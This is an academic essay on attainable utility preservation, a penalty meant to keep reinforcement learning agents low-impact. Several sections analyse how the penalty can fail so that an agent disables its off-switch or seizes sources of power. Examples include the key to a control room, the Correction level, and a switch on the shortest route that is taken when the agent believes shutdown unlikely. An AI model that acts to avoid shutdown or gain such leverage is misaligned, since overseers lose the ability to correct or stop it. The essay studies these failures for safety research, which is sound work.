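Much of the later work on features for arbitrary goals comes from zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent first learns about its world without any task and must then perform well on whatever reward function it receives, with no further training. These methods are meant for solving tasks, and no published power penalty appears to use them. But they produce value estimates for many goals from one learned model, which is what AUP needs.

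The central tool is successor features. Let φ(s) be a list of features of state s, and let a goal be a list of weights w, so that the reward in s is the weighted sum φ(s)·w. The successor features ψ(s,a,w) are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows the best policy for w. The Q-value follows immediately:

Q_w(s,a) = ψ(s,a,w)·w

The AUP difference for goal w would be |(ψ(s,a,w) − ψ(s,∅,w))·w|. One network could therefore supply as many auxiliary goals as the designers want, whereas the 2020 pipeline needed another million steps for each additional goal. The formula is exact only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features.

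In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) tested ten kinds of features on 13 simulated tasks and found that the choice matters a great deal. Autoencoder features, the type that SafeLife used, gave inconsistent results. Laplacian features, which change little between states that follow each other closely, reached 74% of the score of an agent trained directly on each task with the same data. Forward-backward representations, a related method that learns features together with long-term predictions of where the agent will end up, reached 81%.

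The maze task shows why an accurate description can still be a poor source of goals. The agent's coordinates x and y describe its position perfectly, but a weighted sum of them is always highest at an edge or corner, so no choice of weights expresses "stand in the middle of the maze". On a circular track, by contrast, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle can express the goal of reaching any point. SafeLife's single latent variable is even more limited than the coordinates, because the only goal it provides is to increase its value. The Q-values don't separately measure the agent's ability to decrease it.

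*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) calls this dependence the curse of φ and bounds the resulting loss in value. If the best weighted sum is within ε of the true reward in every state, the remaining error can reduce the resulting policy's value by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). At SafeLife's γ of 0.97, the multiplier is about 67, so an error of 0.01 per step can reduce value by up to 0.67. The paper also computes each source of error exactly in a gridworld with 104 states. More features let the agent represent more rewards, but they made the successor features harder to fit for the methods that generalize across goals. This resembles what happened in SafeLife with more latent variables.

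Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) offer another possible explanation in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*. They proved that if w is a random direction in a space with many features, different policies have almost equal expected returns, which leaves the agent hardly any signal to learn from. The proof doesn't apply directly to SafeLife, because it assumes weight vectors of length one, while each SafeLife weight was drawn between 0 and 1. They instead derive the goals from recorded behavior, which improved performance by 20% on average. This would be risky for a power penalty, because the goals would favor what the agent has already done over what it might become able to do.

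*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) replaces reconstruction with prediction. Its features must help to predict where many different policies will lead in the long run, which is closer to measuring what an agent can do than rebuilding an image is. One encoder describes states and another defines the possible goals. But according to *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026), such features still blur rare states. In tasks where fewer than 1% of recorded transitions carry any reward, features that spread information over all their dimensions make the goal hard to distinguish from the background. Encouraging each state to use fewer dimensions raised average success on OGBench, a set of navigation and manipulation tasks, from 38.0% to 48.4%. The agent still fails about half the time, and a power penalty built on these features would inherit those failures.

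No set of features is neutral between all goals. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows formally that the best features depend on which tasks one expects. Designers who use AUP because they can't specify the right goal don't have a list of expected tasks to base the features on.

### A key that costs nothing

An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it rebuild the frames in its training data, so it can leave out a source of power for two reasons. First, random behavior may never reveal the source. An agent that picks at random among nine actions has one chance in 531,441 of performing a given sequence of six. Second, even if the source appears in the frames, it may be too small to matter for reconstruction, however much power it gives. A key that fills one square of a 25 × 25 window takes up 0.16% of the picture.

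Suppose the encoder's single number is the count of live cells on the screen divided by 100. There are 20 live cells now, and from the next step on the agent could keep 30 alive. Next to the agent, a conveyor belt is about to carry away the only key to a control room. The agent can take the key, crush a pattern, or do nothing. Crushing the pattern would permanently lower the number of cells the agent could keep alive from 30 to 25.

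The latent goal gives a reward of 0.20 now and at most 0.30 at every later step. With γ = 0.97, its Q-value for doing nothing is 0.20 + 0.97 · 0.30/0.03 = 9.9. For comparison, the table includes a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in the control room, which it can reach in two steps if it has the key.

| Action | Q-value, latent goal | Penalty at λ = 0.1 | Q-value, control room goal | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
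|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crush the pattern | 8.3 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the key | 9.9 | **0** | 31.4 | **3.1** |

The penalty based on the latent goal protects the cells but does not protect the key. The goal itself is the reason, and more training wouldn't help because these Q-values are already exact.

The best defense of AUP here is that a goal can respond to things its features omit. If the control room had space for another 30 cells, the key would raise the highest cell count the agent could reach, and the exact Q-value for taking it would rise from 9.9 to 19.3. The penalty would then be 0.94, even though the encoder still omits keys. A learned Q-network would show this only if the auxiliary agent had found out what the key does. Turner and colleagues rely on a link between different goals, which is plausible for very general abilities, such as avoiding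 shutdown, but much less plausible for a key or password that opens one system, since that system is irrelevant to most arbitrary goals.

Designers can also add goals by hand. Turner points out that an agent with a Q-function for an auxiliary goal becomes sensitive to every event that matters to that goal, and suggests reusing goals from earlier training, such as handling vases or making widgets. The agent's own task reward could also serve as an auxiliary goal. A goal about the control room would fix the example above, but someone would have to think of it first. Random goals were attractive because they seemed to make this unnecessary.

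### Testing for blind spots

In a simulator, the most direct test is to create two copies of a state that differ only in whether the agent holds the key. If the encoder gives both the same number, the auxiliary reward is the same with or without the key. The tester should then compare the Q-values too, since the key may still affect them indirectly. If those are also equal even though the agent can demonstrably do more with the key, the penalty fails to measure that gain in power.

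A second test, based on Touati and colleagues' method, covers goals that the designers care about. The tester writes down a reward, such as 1 for being in the control room, finds the weighted sum of features that fits it best, and compares the resulting policy with an agent trained directly on that reward. If the directly trained agent does much better, the features, or the values learned from them, miss an ability that could have been learned from the data. The fit alone can mislead when the goal is rare. If the agent is in the control room in 1% of the frames, a formula that always gives 0 is right 99% of the time, so the sample should contain as many frames from inside the room as from outside.

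This comparison can itself mislead because both agents learn from the same data. If the recorded behavior never reached the control room, they may both fail, and the gap between them will look small. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists access to good exploration during pre-training among the challenges of zero-shot methods. Testers would need to collect some data deliberately, for example by having a person pick up the key and use it.

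Both tests also require someone to suspect that the features hide the key. In a small world, a program could search for hidden abilities without that suspicion. It would train the encoder as usual, find pairs of states with nearly equal latent values, and compute each state's exact optimal values for thousands of random rewards over the raw states. Pairs whose optimal values differ greatly would reveal abilities that the features hide. Random rewards are impractical for training in SafeLife, but they would work in a gridworld with a hundred states, where a designer could test the search by putting a key in one corner and checking whether the program finds it.

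## Errors in learned value estimates

In the key example, the Q-values were exact and the problem was the auxiliary goal. An agent can also learn the wrong Q-values for a goal that covers an ability well. The AUP penalty is sensitive to such errors because it subtracts one Q-value from another, and the two are often large and nearly equal.

### Too little training

In a deterministic world without negative rewards, a table of Q-values that starts at zero approaches the true values from below. Until training is complete, the estimates of attainable utility are too low.

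Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends on a certain square, and the agent can stay there forever. The true value of staying is 1/(1 − γ). With a learning rate of 1, as in the 2019 gridworlds, each visit replaces the stored value Q with 1 + γQ.

| Discount factor γ | True value | Stored value after 100 visits | Visits needed to come within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
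| 0.9 | 10 | 10.0 | 44 |
| 0.996 (the 2019 default) | 250 | 82.6 | about 1,150 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 95.2 | about 4,600 |

The 2019 agents made at most 120,000 updates per table (6,000 episodes of up to twenty steps). Turner's blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation* puts the Correction level at about 19 states. With five actions in each state, an even spread would give each state-action pair at most about 1,260 updates, but real exploration is uneven, so some pairs would get fewer.

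In Options, a level where the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, Turner and colleagues got the best results at a γ of about 0.996. Performance fell as γ approached 1, which they attribute to the auxiliary values needing more samples. At a low γ, the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so ordinary movement incurred a large penalty.

Underestimation distorts the penalty when it affects one action more than another. Suppose a door is about to lock for good. The agent's attainable utility for some goal is 100 if it does nothing and 130 if it goes through. If the agent has never explored the far side, it may estimate 100 for both actions, which makes the penalty 0 instead of 30. If it estimates 70 for going through, it mistakes a gain of 30 for a loss of 30, but the penalty is still 30 because it is the absolute value of the difference.

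In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues learned the auxiliary Q-values by modifying the value function in PPO. That function estimates the reward that the policy being trained will earn, which may be far less than the best policy would earn. If the auxiliary agent still plays poorly after its million training steps, the estimate of attainable utility will be too low, even if the network predicts that agent's results perfectly.

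### The maximum of noisy estimates

Q-learning also has a bias in the other direction. Each update uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. For example, suppose two actions each have a true value of 10, and their estimates have independent errors that are equally likely to be +1 or −1. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, so it averages 10.5 even though the errors average zero.

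Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explain in *Deep Double Q-learning* that the update then passes the inflated value back to earlier states. If every step adds the same inflation b, the total can reach γb/(1 − γ), or 249b at γ = 0.996.

*ADDQ* (2025) gives a lower bound of order σ√(k log k)/√n on the expected overestimation in a simple decision problem, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, k the number of actions and n the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes only halves the bound.

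*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports a simulation that added zero-mean noise to the Q-values used in each update. Q-learning's estimates settled above the optimal values. The noise barely affected SARSA, which averages over the actions its current policy would take. But SARSA estimates what the agent will get under that policy, whereas AUP requires an estimate of what it could get under an optimal policy.

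Double Q-learning is a more suitable remedy. It keeps two sets of value estimates. It uses one to choose the best next action and the other to value that action, so an overestimate in the first set is less likely to inflate the result. Double DQN, a common version for neural networks, uses a delayed copy of the same network as its second set, so the two sets share many errors.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared Double DQN's predicted returns with its actual returns in 57 Atari games and found that it overestimated in all of them except Montezuma's Revenge. Their method, which trains two sets of estimates on top of shared network layers, reduced the overestimation in 42 games. A version with two separate networks lowered the estimates further, often below the actual returns, but it played worse than the version with shared layers.

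Overestimation also appears in cooperative games. *QSIM* (2026) found that QMIX, a method for training teams of agents, accumulated a substantial upward bias on several challenging StarCraft maps.

Inflation in the value estimates rarely cancels between the action and the no-op, because it tends to be greater where estimates are noisier or the agent has more actions to choose from. An action that leads to unfamiliar states may therefore look more empowering than it is, which makes its penalty too high. If the action destroys an ability, the same inflation hides part of the loss and makes the penalty too low.

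### Actions the agent rarely tries

An agent learns most about the actions it takes often. Late in training in the 2019 gridworlds, the agent took the action that looked best 80% of the time, so it collected little new data about the others. Errors in the no-op's estimated value matter most, because the penalty compares every other action in the same state with the no-op. If Q(s,∅) is too high by 5, that error enters the penalty for all four moves. An agent pursuing its task may rarely do nothing, so Q(s,∅) may be one of its least tested estimates.

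Unrepresentative training data can lead an agent to overestimate the value of its mistakes. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examined robots that a person could take over when they went wrong. With an existing training method, HIL-SERL, the robot's value estimates for its poor actions were too high on all five tasks, by an average of 0.019 when picking up an object and 0.114 when inserting one. The paper attributes this to episodes that ended in success after the person stepped in, because training passed credit for the success back to the earlier mistakes.

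Auxiliary Q-values could go wrong in the same way. If staff repaired everything an agent broke during training, the agent would learn that breaking things hardly reduces its attainable utility. The penalty would then be too low in a workplace where nobody makes repairs.

### Networks that flatten differences

Updating a neural network's value estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states, because the network doesn't store a separate value for each state. This makes large environments manageable, but it can blur the local differences that a power penalty measures.

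Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, studied errors in critics, the value functions that PPO trains alongside a policy. They trained language models on mathematics problems. To get reference values, they had the model complete each answer 128 to 256 times from each of many points within it, and calculated the share of completions that were correct. This share often changed sharply from one point to the next while the critic's prediction stayed almost flat, and sometimes the two moved in opposite directions. In FrozenLake, a maze game, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate on larger mazes with the same training settings.

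Part of the cause is the training objective. Each answer receives a single reward R at the end, and the critic learns to predict that same R from every position. If v_t is its prediction at position t and v̄ is the average prediction, then

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of v_t

Minimizing the left-hand side therefore also discourages the predictions from varying within an answer. The other cause Li and colleagues identify is that neighboring positions share nearly all their text and produce nearly the same update. When they trained the critic on only a few widely spaced positions in each answer, its squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points along the answer.

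Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found critics that had lost almost all local detail. Their average error on partial solutions to mathematics problems was between 0.152 and 0.169, depending on the settings, while using the average score of all attempts at the same problem gave an error of 0.164. *Start Classifying* (2026) found that a standard critic was overconfident about partial answers that were likely to fail. Training the critic to predict probabilities over a range of possible values made it better calibrated.

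A flat estimator gives nearly the same value after every action, so it makes power penalties too small. Even the penalty for disabling an off-switch is close to zero. But none of these critics was used to compute a power penalty, and auxiliary goals usually give rewards at many steps instead of one at the end. The first cause of flattening may therefore be weaker in AUP, but neighboring states are still similar.

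### What subtraction does to the errors

If every learned Q-value is within ε of the true one, the difference between an action's value and the no-op's can be wrong by up to 2ε, because one may be too high by ε and the other too low by ε. Averaging over auxiliary goals doesn't improve this worst case.

Errors in value estimates matter most when the values are large and the differences between them are small. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent remains on. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The correct difference is 1, but a 1% error in a value of 250 is 2.5. If both values can be off by that much, the size of the measured difference could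 be anything from 0 to 6.

Such small gaps are common. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, in the Atari game Seaquest, the values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. A 1% error in a value of 15 is 0.15, almost four times that gap.

An error shared by the values for the action and the no-op cancels only if the penalty is unscaled. The 2019 version divides by the baseline values, so the error remains in the denominator. If the values for an action and the no-op are 60 and 50, the scaled difference is 10/50 = 0.2. If both estimates are too high by 50, the difference is still 10, but the scaled difference falls to 10/100 = 0.1.

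Value errors can do less harm in ordinary reinforcement learning than in AUP. PPO uses a critic mainly as a baseline for judging whether an outcome was better than expected. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that when an imperfect critic is used only as a baseline, it makes policy updates noisier but leaves them correct on average. AUP puts the value estimates into the reward, so their errors change which behavior earns the most reward.

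### Why noise favors doing nothing

Random errors don't average out in an AUP penalty, because the absolute value turns negative errors into positive ones. Suppose that an action has no effect on any auxiliary goal, and that its learned Q-values and those of the no-op have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two such values has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, and its average absolute size is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. An action with a real effect receives a more accurate penalty:

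| True change in attainable utility | Average measured change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13σ |
| 1σ | 1.40σ |
| 2σ | 2.10σ |
| 3σ | 3.02σ |

Noise therefore inflates the penalty most for harmless actions. It also makes small effects hard to distinguish from no effect, since a true change of σ raises the average measured change by only 0.27σ. Adding auxiliary goals makes the penalty more consistent but doesn't lower its average, because AUP takes absolute values before averaging over the goals.

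The no-op's penalty is always zero, however wrong Q(s,∅) is. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 after ten harmless steps, with λ = 0.1, σ = 1 and no scaling. The average penalty is 0.113 per step, or 1.13 for the whole task. Ignoring discounting, the agent does better by taking the no-op throughout. At σ = 0.5, the total penalty is 0.56 and the task is still worth doing.

These figures assume independent errors. When the same network produces both values, they usually share some of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the penalty for a harmless action falls from 1.13σ to about 0.36σ. The errors may also persist from one visit to the next, in which case an agent can learn to prefer actions whose errors lower the penalty.

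The SafeLife results are compatible with a push toward inaction but don't isolate it. Turner and colleagues found that the agent became more cautious when λ rose to 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at higher settings. A large enough λ would have that effect even with perfect Q-values. The AUP agent's episodes lasted about 780 steps on append-still, compared with 472 for plain PPO, but were a third shorter than PPO's on append-spawn.

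One way to reduce the noise is to avoid subtracting large numbers. Turner and colleagues suggest directly learning the auxiliary advantage over inaction, which is the difference between Q_i(s,a) and Q_i(s,∅). In the off-switch example, a network would then learn the number 1 instead of 250 and 249, and a 1% error would be only 0.01. A related option, the dueling architecture, splits each Q-value into a state part and an action part, so any error in the state part cancels exactly when two actions are compared. Either method would still penalize harmless actions too heavily because of whatever noise remained.

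### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Turner and colleagues proved that Q-learning with the AUP reward converges with probability 1 for every state and action. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, actions and auxiliary goals, and a γ below 1. The agent must explore without limit while its policy gradually becomes greedy, increasingly picking the action with the highest estimated value. The learning rates must sum to infinity, and their squares to a finite number. Any scale in the penalty must stay positive and converge.

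The proof has three steps. First, the auxiliary Q-values converge by the standard theorem for Q-learning. Second, since each difference contains at most two errors per goal, the penalty converges as well, and so does the penalized reward. Finally, the Q-values that govern behavior converge because the reward they are based on has almost stopped changing.

The last step requires great precision when γ is close to 1. To keep these Q-values within ε of their limits, the proof requires the reward to be within ε(1 − γ)/2 of its own limit. At γ = 0.996, that tolerance is 0.002ε.

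The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the default learning rate of 1 in the experiments doesn't even meet its conditions, because the squares of a constant rate have an infinite sum. (In a deterministic world, Q-learning can converge at that rate anyway.)

SafeLife is much further from the theorem's assumptions, because it has billions of states and the auxiliary agent never sees most of them. The proof also relies on a separate stored value for each state and action, which a neural network doesn't have. The auxiliary network stops training before the penalized agent starts to learn, so any remaining error is permanent.

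Even if the agent's value estimates converged completely, this would guarantee only that the agent had computed the intended penalty. Overman and Bayati note that AUP gives no formal guarantee about how often an agent will violate a safety requirement.

### The Sushi anomaly

An early version of the 2019 experiments shows that a policy can go wrong even when the final auxiliary values are good. In a level called Sushi, the agent had to reach a goal without stopping a person from eating the sushi. With an impact budget of N = 90, the agent was "clingy", meaning it interfered to keep its surroundings as they were.

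Turner suspected that the problem came from the online learning process, in which the agent learns its auxiliary values and its behavior at the same time. Planning agents that used the learned auxiliary Q-values with the same budget consistently behaved well, so those values were probably not the cause. Turner later confirmed this and updated the paper. In the published version, the agent that learns online passes a very similar level, Interference, where it must not stop a pallet from reaching a person.

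Turner's note does not specify the mechanism, but a likely one is that the penalty kept changing during training. Early in a run, the auxiliary tables are inaccurate, and so are the penalties computed from them. The table that governs behavior is trained on those penalties and may still reflect them after the auxiliary tables have improved. The theorem guarantees that these effects disappear with unlimited training, but a run of 6,000 episodes may end before they do.

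### Checking estimates against outcomes

Designers can easily miss such errors if they test an estimator against its own predictions. Q-learning and many critics train on targets that include their own estimates of later states. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that a critic soon explained almost all the variation in such targets while policy training remained unstable. The share of variation explained became reasonable once the critic was trained on, and compared with, the rewards the agent actually received.

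For a power penalty, a tester could start two copies of a simulator in the same state. The agent takes the action in one copy and does nothing in the other, and the auxiliary policy then takes over in both. The tester can directly check the learned difference against the difference between the two discounted reward totals, averaged over many runs. At γ = 0.996, each run would need about 1,150 steps to include 99% of the total weight on future rewards. The comparison can reveal only abilities that the auxiliary policy has learned to use.

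## Baselines predicted by the agent's own model

A tester can run two copies of a simulator to compare the results of acting and doing nothing, but a deployed agent can do only one of the two. When it acts, it has to predict the baseline in its penalty, which is what would have happened if it had done nothing. Most designs make this prediction with the agent's own Q-values or world model. Naiff and Goel point out that the same imperfect model then computes both the baseline and the deviation from it, and they found almost no research on the consequences.

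### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning the state of the world when the designers switched the agent on. If the agent recorded that state, it doesn't need a forecast. But the world also changes on its own, and this baseline penalizes the agent for those changes too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this baseline in a version of the Sushi level where a conveyor belt carries the dish to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. With a starting-state baseline, however, both AUP and relative reachability led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

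The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But it may have a reason to undo its own work. In another level, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt.

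Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It is the world that would follow if the agent skipped only the action it is considering. The agent is penalized once for each action, when it takes it, and reversing the action later does not reduce the penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this can also be a drawback. If an agent opens the front door to go shopping, the wind may knock over a vase indoors. The agent is penalized for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door.

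| Baseline | What the model must predict | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Nothing, if the agent kept a record | The agent prevents ordinary change |
| Inaction | Everything since the agent started | The agent undoes its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | One step, or more if effects are delayed | The agent has no reason to undo harmful delayed effects |

The inaction baseline is the hardest to predict with a learned model. After 1,000 steps of work, it requires a 1,000-step forecast of a world that nobody has observed, and the forecast grows longer with every step. The stepwise baseline starts each forecast from the agent's current situation. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using a perfect model to predict the no-op's effects, and left learned baselines to future work.

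Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless, but on a winding road, a car crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving such a car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. AUP also penalizes gains, so it heavily penalizes steering, which preserves abilities that the crash would have destroyed. A default such as "follow the road" would be better, but defining one for every task is hard. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem for any task that requires continuous control.

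### Rollouts and the off-switch

The off-switch example from the discussion of value errors shows why one step is often not enough. The penalty for disabling the switch was only 1 (250 minus 249), because a Q-value is the return from taking an action and then acting optimally, and an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step. An agent that kept doing nothing would shut down and get 0. Compared with that outcome, disabling the switch changes attainable utility by 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996.

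To get the larger number, the agent needs two rollouts, which are sequences of steps that its model simulates from the current state. In the first, the agent takes the action and then does nothing until a chosen time. In the second, it does nothing throughout. The program then calculates the difference between the auxiliary values of the two final states. Here the agent is still on at the end of the first rollout, with a value of 250, and off at the end of the second, with a value of 0.

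A comparison at one chosen time misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the rollouts at every step, using a weighted average:

rollout value = (1 − γ) · sum over k of γ^k · V(state after k no-ops)

With this formula, a lasting change that begins nine steps from now keeps 96% of its weight at γ = 0.996. The formula has no cutoff, but the model has to predict much further ahead, because half of the total weight falls on states at least 173 steps away.

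Lindner and colleagues object to following the action with no-ops. A robot that jumps and then does nothing can't prepare to land, so the rollout predicts a fall that the real robot would avoid. They suggest letting the agent's current policy continue after the action instead. But if the baseline rollout still consisted of no-ops, the penalty for the first action would include the effects of everything the agent did afterward.

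### The Correction level

Turner and colleagues tested the off-switch problem in a gridworld called Correction. An indicator turns yellow one step before shutdown and red at shutdown. The agent can disable the switch by touching it. If it doesn't do this within two steps, the episode ends. The agent can't reach its goal in that time, so the best result is that it leaves the switch alone and doesn't finish the task.

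| Agent | Comparison | Leaves the switch alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free AUP | Stepwise inaction, one step | No |
| AUP planner | Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Yes |
| Inaction planner | World in which the agent never acted | Yes |
| Starting-state planner | Starting state | No |
| Decrease-only planner | Stepwise inaction, with rollouts, counting only losses | No |

The model-free agent passed the other four levels. In Correction, it left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and a penalty that strong gave it no reason to reach the goal. The planner passed all five levels. It used the model-free agent's learned auxiliary values and the same γ and λ, so better value estimates can't explain its success. Unlike the model-free agent, it had a perfect model of the level and could plan nine steps ahead.

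The starting-state planner is less certain to fail. In a similar level, Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible.

The length of the rollouts made no difference as long as they covered the relevant events, and in Correction shutdown comes almost at once. Suppose instead that the operators intend to switch the agent off at step 500. A nine-step rollout in which the agent does nothing would end with the agent still on and the switch still within reach. The auxiliary value at that point is about 250, the same as if the agent had disabled the switch, so the penalty for disabling it is close to zero even with a perfect model. Covering such cases requires longer rollouts, which are harder for a learned model to predict accurately.

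### How errors grow with distance

A learned model uses its own prediction for one step as the starting point for the next, so a small mistake can grow. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough formula for how large the error can become after H steps:

error ≈ ε · L^H / (L − 1)

Here ε is the largest error in a single step, and L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the result is 0.24 after nine steps and about 12 after fifty. If L is below 1, earlier errors shrink and the total stays bounded.

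An error distorts the penalty most when it affects only one of the two rollouts. Suppose an action is harmless but leads to unfamiliar surroundings, where the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance of shutdown at every step. Over nine steps that adds up to 8.6%, and the false penalty is 0.086 · 250, or about 22. Over fifty steps the false penalty is about 99. Detecting a distant shutdown requires long rollouts, which also accumulate more of this error.

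Recent measurements show that accuracy over long horizons remains a problem. *SkyJEPA* (2026) tested models of a flying quadrotor both by feeding them their own predictions and by giving them the true state at every step. After about 12 steps, a conventional model had a larger error when fed its own predictions, and by step 60 that error was 2.4 times as large as when it was given the true state. A model that predicts in a learned, compressed representation did better. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100 steps of robot manipulation in three world models. All three looked similar early on, but by the end one model's predictions were severely corrupted in every trajectory shown. An improved training method reduced the corruption but did not eliminate it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the available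 remedies and concludes that none eliminates compounding errors.

One partial remedy is to predict in fewer, longer steps. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model that predicted in short steps was more accurate up to about one second ahead, but a model that predicted the whole interval in one step was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. A power penalty could use a one-step model to predict the result of a long pause, if the model's training data contained long pauses.

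Designers can't choose a model for this purpose by its one-step accuracy alone. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three trained versions of one world model in a task that requires moving a point between two rooms. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. For nearby goals, the more accurate versions planned better. For distant goals, the least accurate version planned best, and the other two ended up farther from the goal than random actions did. The evidence is thin (one toy task with a single random seed), but it shows that a model with better one-step accuracy can be worse at planning for distant goals.

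A rollout can also look stable while ignoring a change that affects the agent's real performance. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) studied DreamerV3, a widely used agent that learns from imagined experience, as it controlled a simulated walking figure on floors with different amounts of friction. When they lowered the friction from 0.5 to 0.1, the agent's real reward fell from about 650 to about 200. A measure of how its imagined movements unfolded stayed flat across the whole range of friction, although the same measure did change with friction in the real physics. The model saw only five observations before each rollout, which may have been too few to reveal the friction, and the study tested only one body and one family of models. If the same weakness affected a power penalty, an agent that spilled oil on a warehouse floor would predict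 much the same future with the oil as without it, and would receive almost no penalty.

### A penalty that depends on belief

It is harder to predict whether somebody will press an off-switch than how a robot arm will move. A toy example Turner devised in 2018 shows how directly the penalty depends on this prediction. The agent stands in the leftmost of three squares, and a person may shut it down unless it disables the switch first. The three auxiliary goals are to be in the left, center or right square. Each is worth 1 if the agent can achieve it, and 0 after shutdown.

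If the agent assigns probability p to shutdown, disabling the switch raises each of the three values by p on average, so the penalty is also p, regardless of the real probability. The penalty is 0.95 if the agent's estimate is 95% and 0.001 if it is 0.1%.

The example uses the same settings as the paint problem, which amount to λ = 2. At 95%, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1.9. Since the task's reward is at most 1, the agent leaves the switch alone, even if it can complete its task only by staying on.

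The agent might be wrong about what people will do. Turner considered an agent that gives shutdown a 0.1% chance and is already in the square it wants to occupy. The person has to spend one turn taking out the switch before pressing it. When the agent sees this, it predicts that it will almost certainly be shut down. Its baseline, the forecast for doing nothing, therefore updates before the person can press the switch, and the penalty for disabling the switch is again 1.9.

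The argument works because the agent's only motive here for disabling the switch is to avoid shutdown, which is worth at most p · 1, while the penalty is 2p. A mistaken belief shrinks both by the same factor, so the penalty stays larger than the gain whatever the agent believes.

### A switch on the way to the goal

The two sides no longer shrink together if the agent has another reason to disable the switch. Suppose the shortest route to the goal runs through the square with the switch, and walking over the switch disables it. The goal is worth 1 by this route and 0.9 by a slower detour. Let p be the chance the agent assigns to somebody shutting it down before it arrives, and keep the penalty from the previous example. Going through the switch scores 1 − 2p. Going around it scores 0.9 · (1 − p), because the agent gets nothing if it is shut down on the way.

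| Believed chance of shutdown | Through the switch | Around the switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.90 | 0.05 | Around |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.81 | Around |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 | Through |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.899 | Through |

If the agent puts the probability of shutdown below about 9%, it disables the switch, because the low estimate shrinks the penalty but not the time the shortcut saves. If the operators actually intend to shut the agent down with a probability of 95%, the penalty should be 1.9, but the agent calculates 0.002. Updating the baseline doesn't help, because the agent may walk over the switch before anyone reaches for it.

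Raising λ is a poor solution. To deter an agent with a belief of 0.1%, λ would have to be about 101. At that level, any action that changed average attainable utility by 1% would incur a penalty of 1.01, more than the whole task is worth.

In 2018 Turner thought inaccurate models were unlikely to allow a large impact in practice, since an agent with a terrible model probably couldn't achieve much unless somebody put it next to the means to do so. That is reasonable for an agent that is wrong about everything, but the agent in this example has an excellent model that is wrong about only one fact, the operators' intentions. It also starts near the switch, as many real machines would.

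Good calibration would limit the harm but not remove it. If the chance of shutdown in each such case really is 0.1%, the operators would need the switch before the agent arrives in only one case in a thousand. But they would also be without it on every later occasion, and a forecast that ends when the agent arrives doesn't include those occasions.

### How people react to an idle agent

An agent that predicts what would happen if it did nothing must also predict how people would respond. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, define low impact by comparison with a world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To make that world possible, they send the starting signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They acknowledge in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably doubt their probability estimates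 and just try again. The AI would then soon be running in the baseline world too, unless the designers told it to ignore later attempts.

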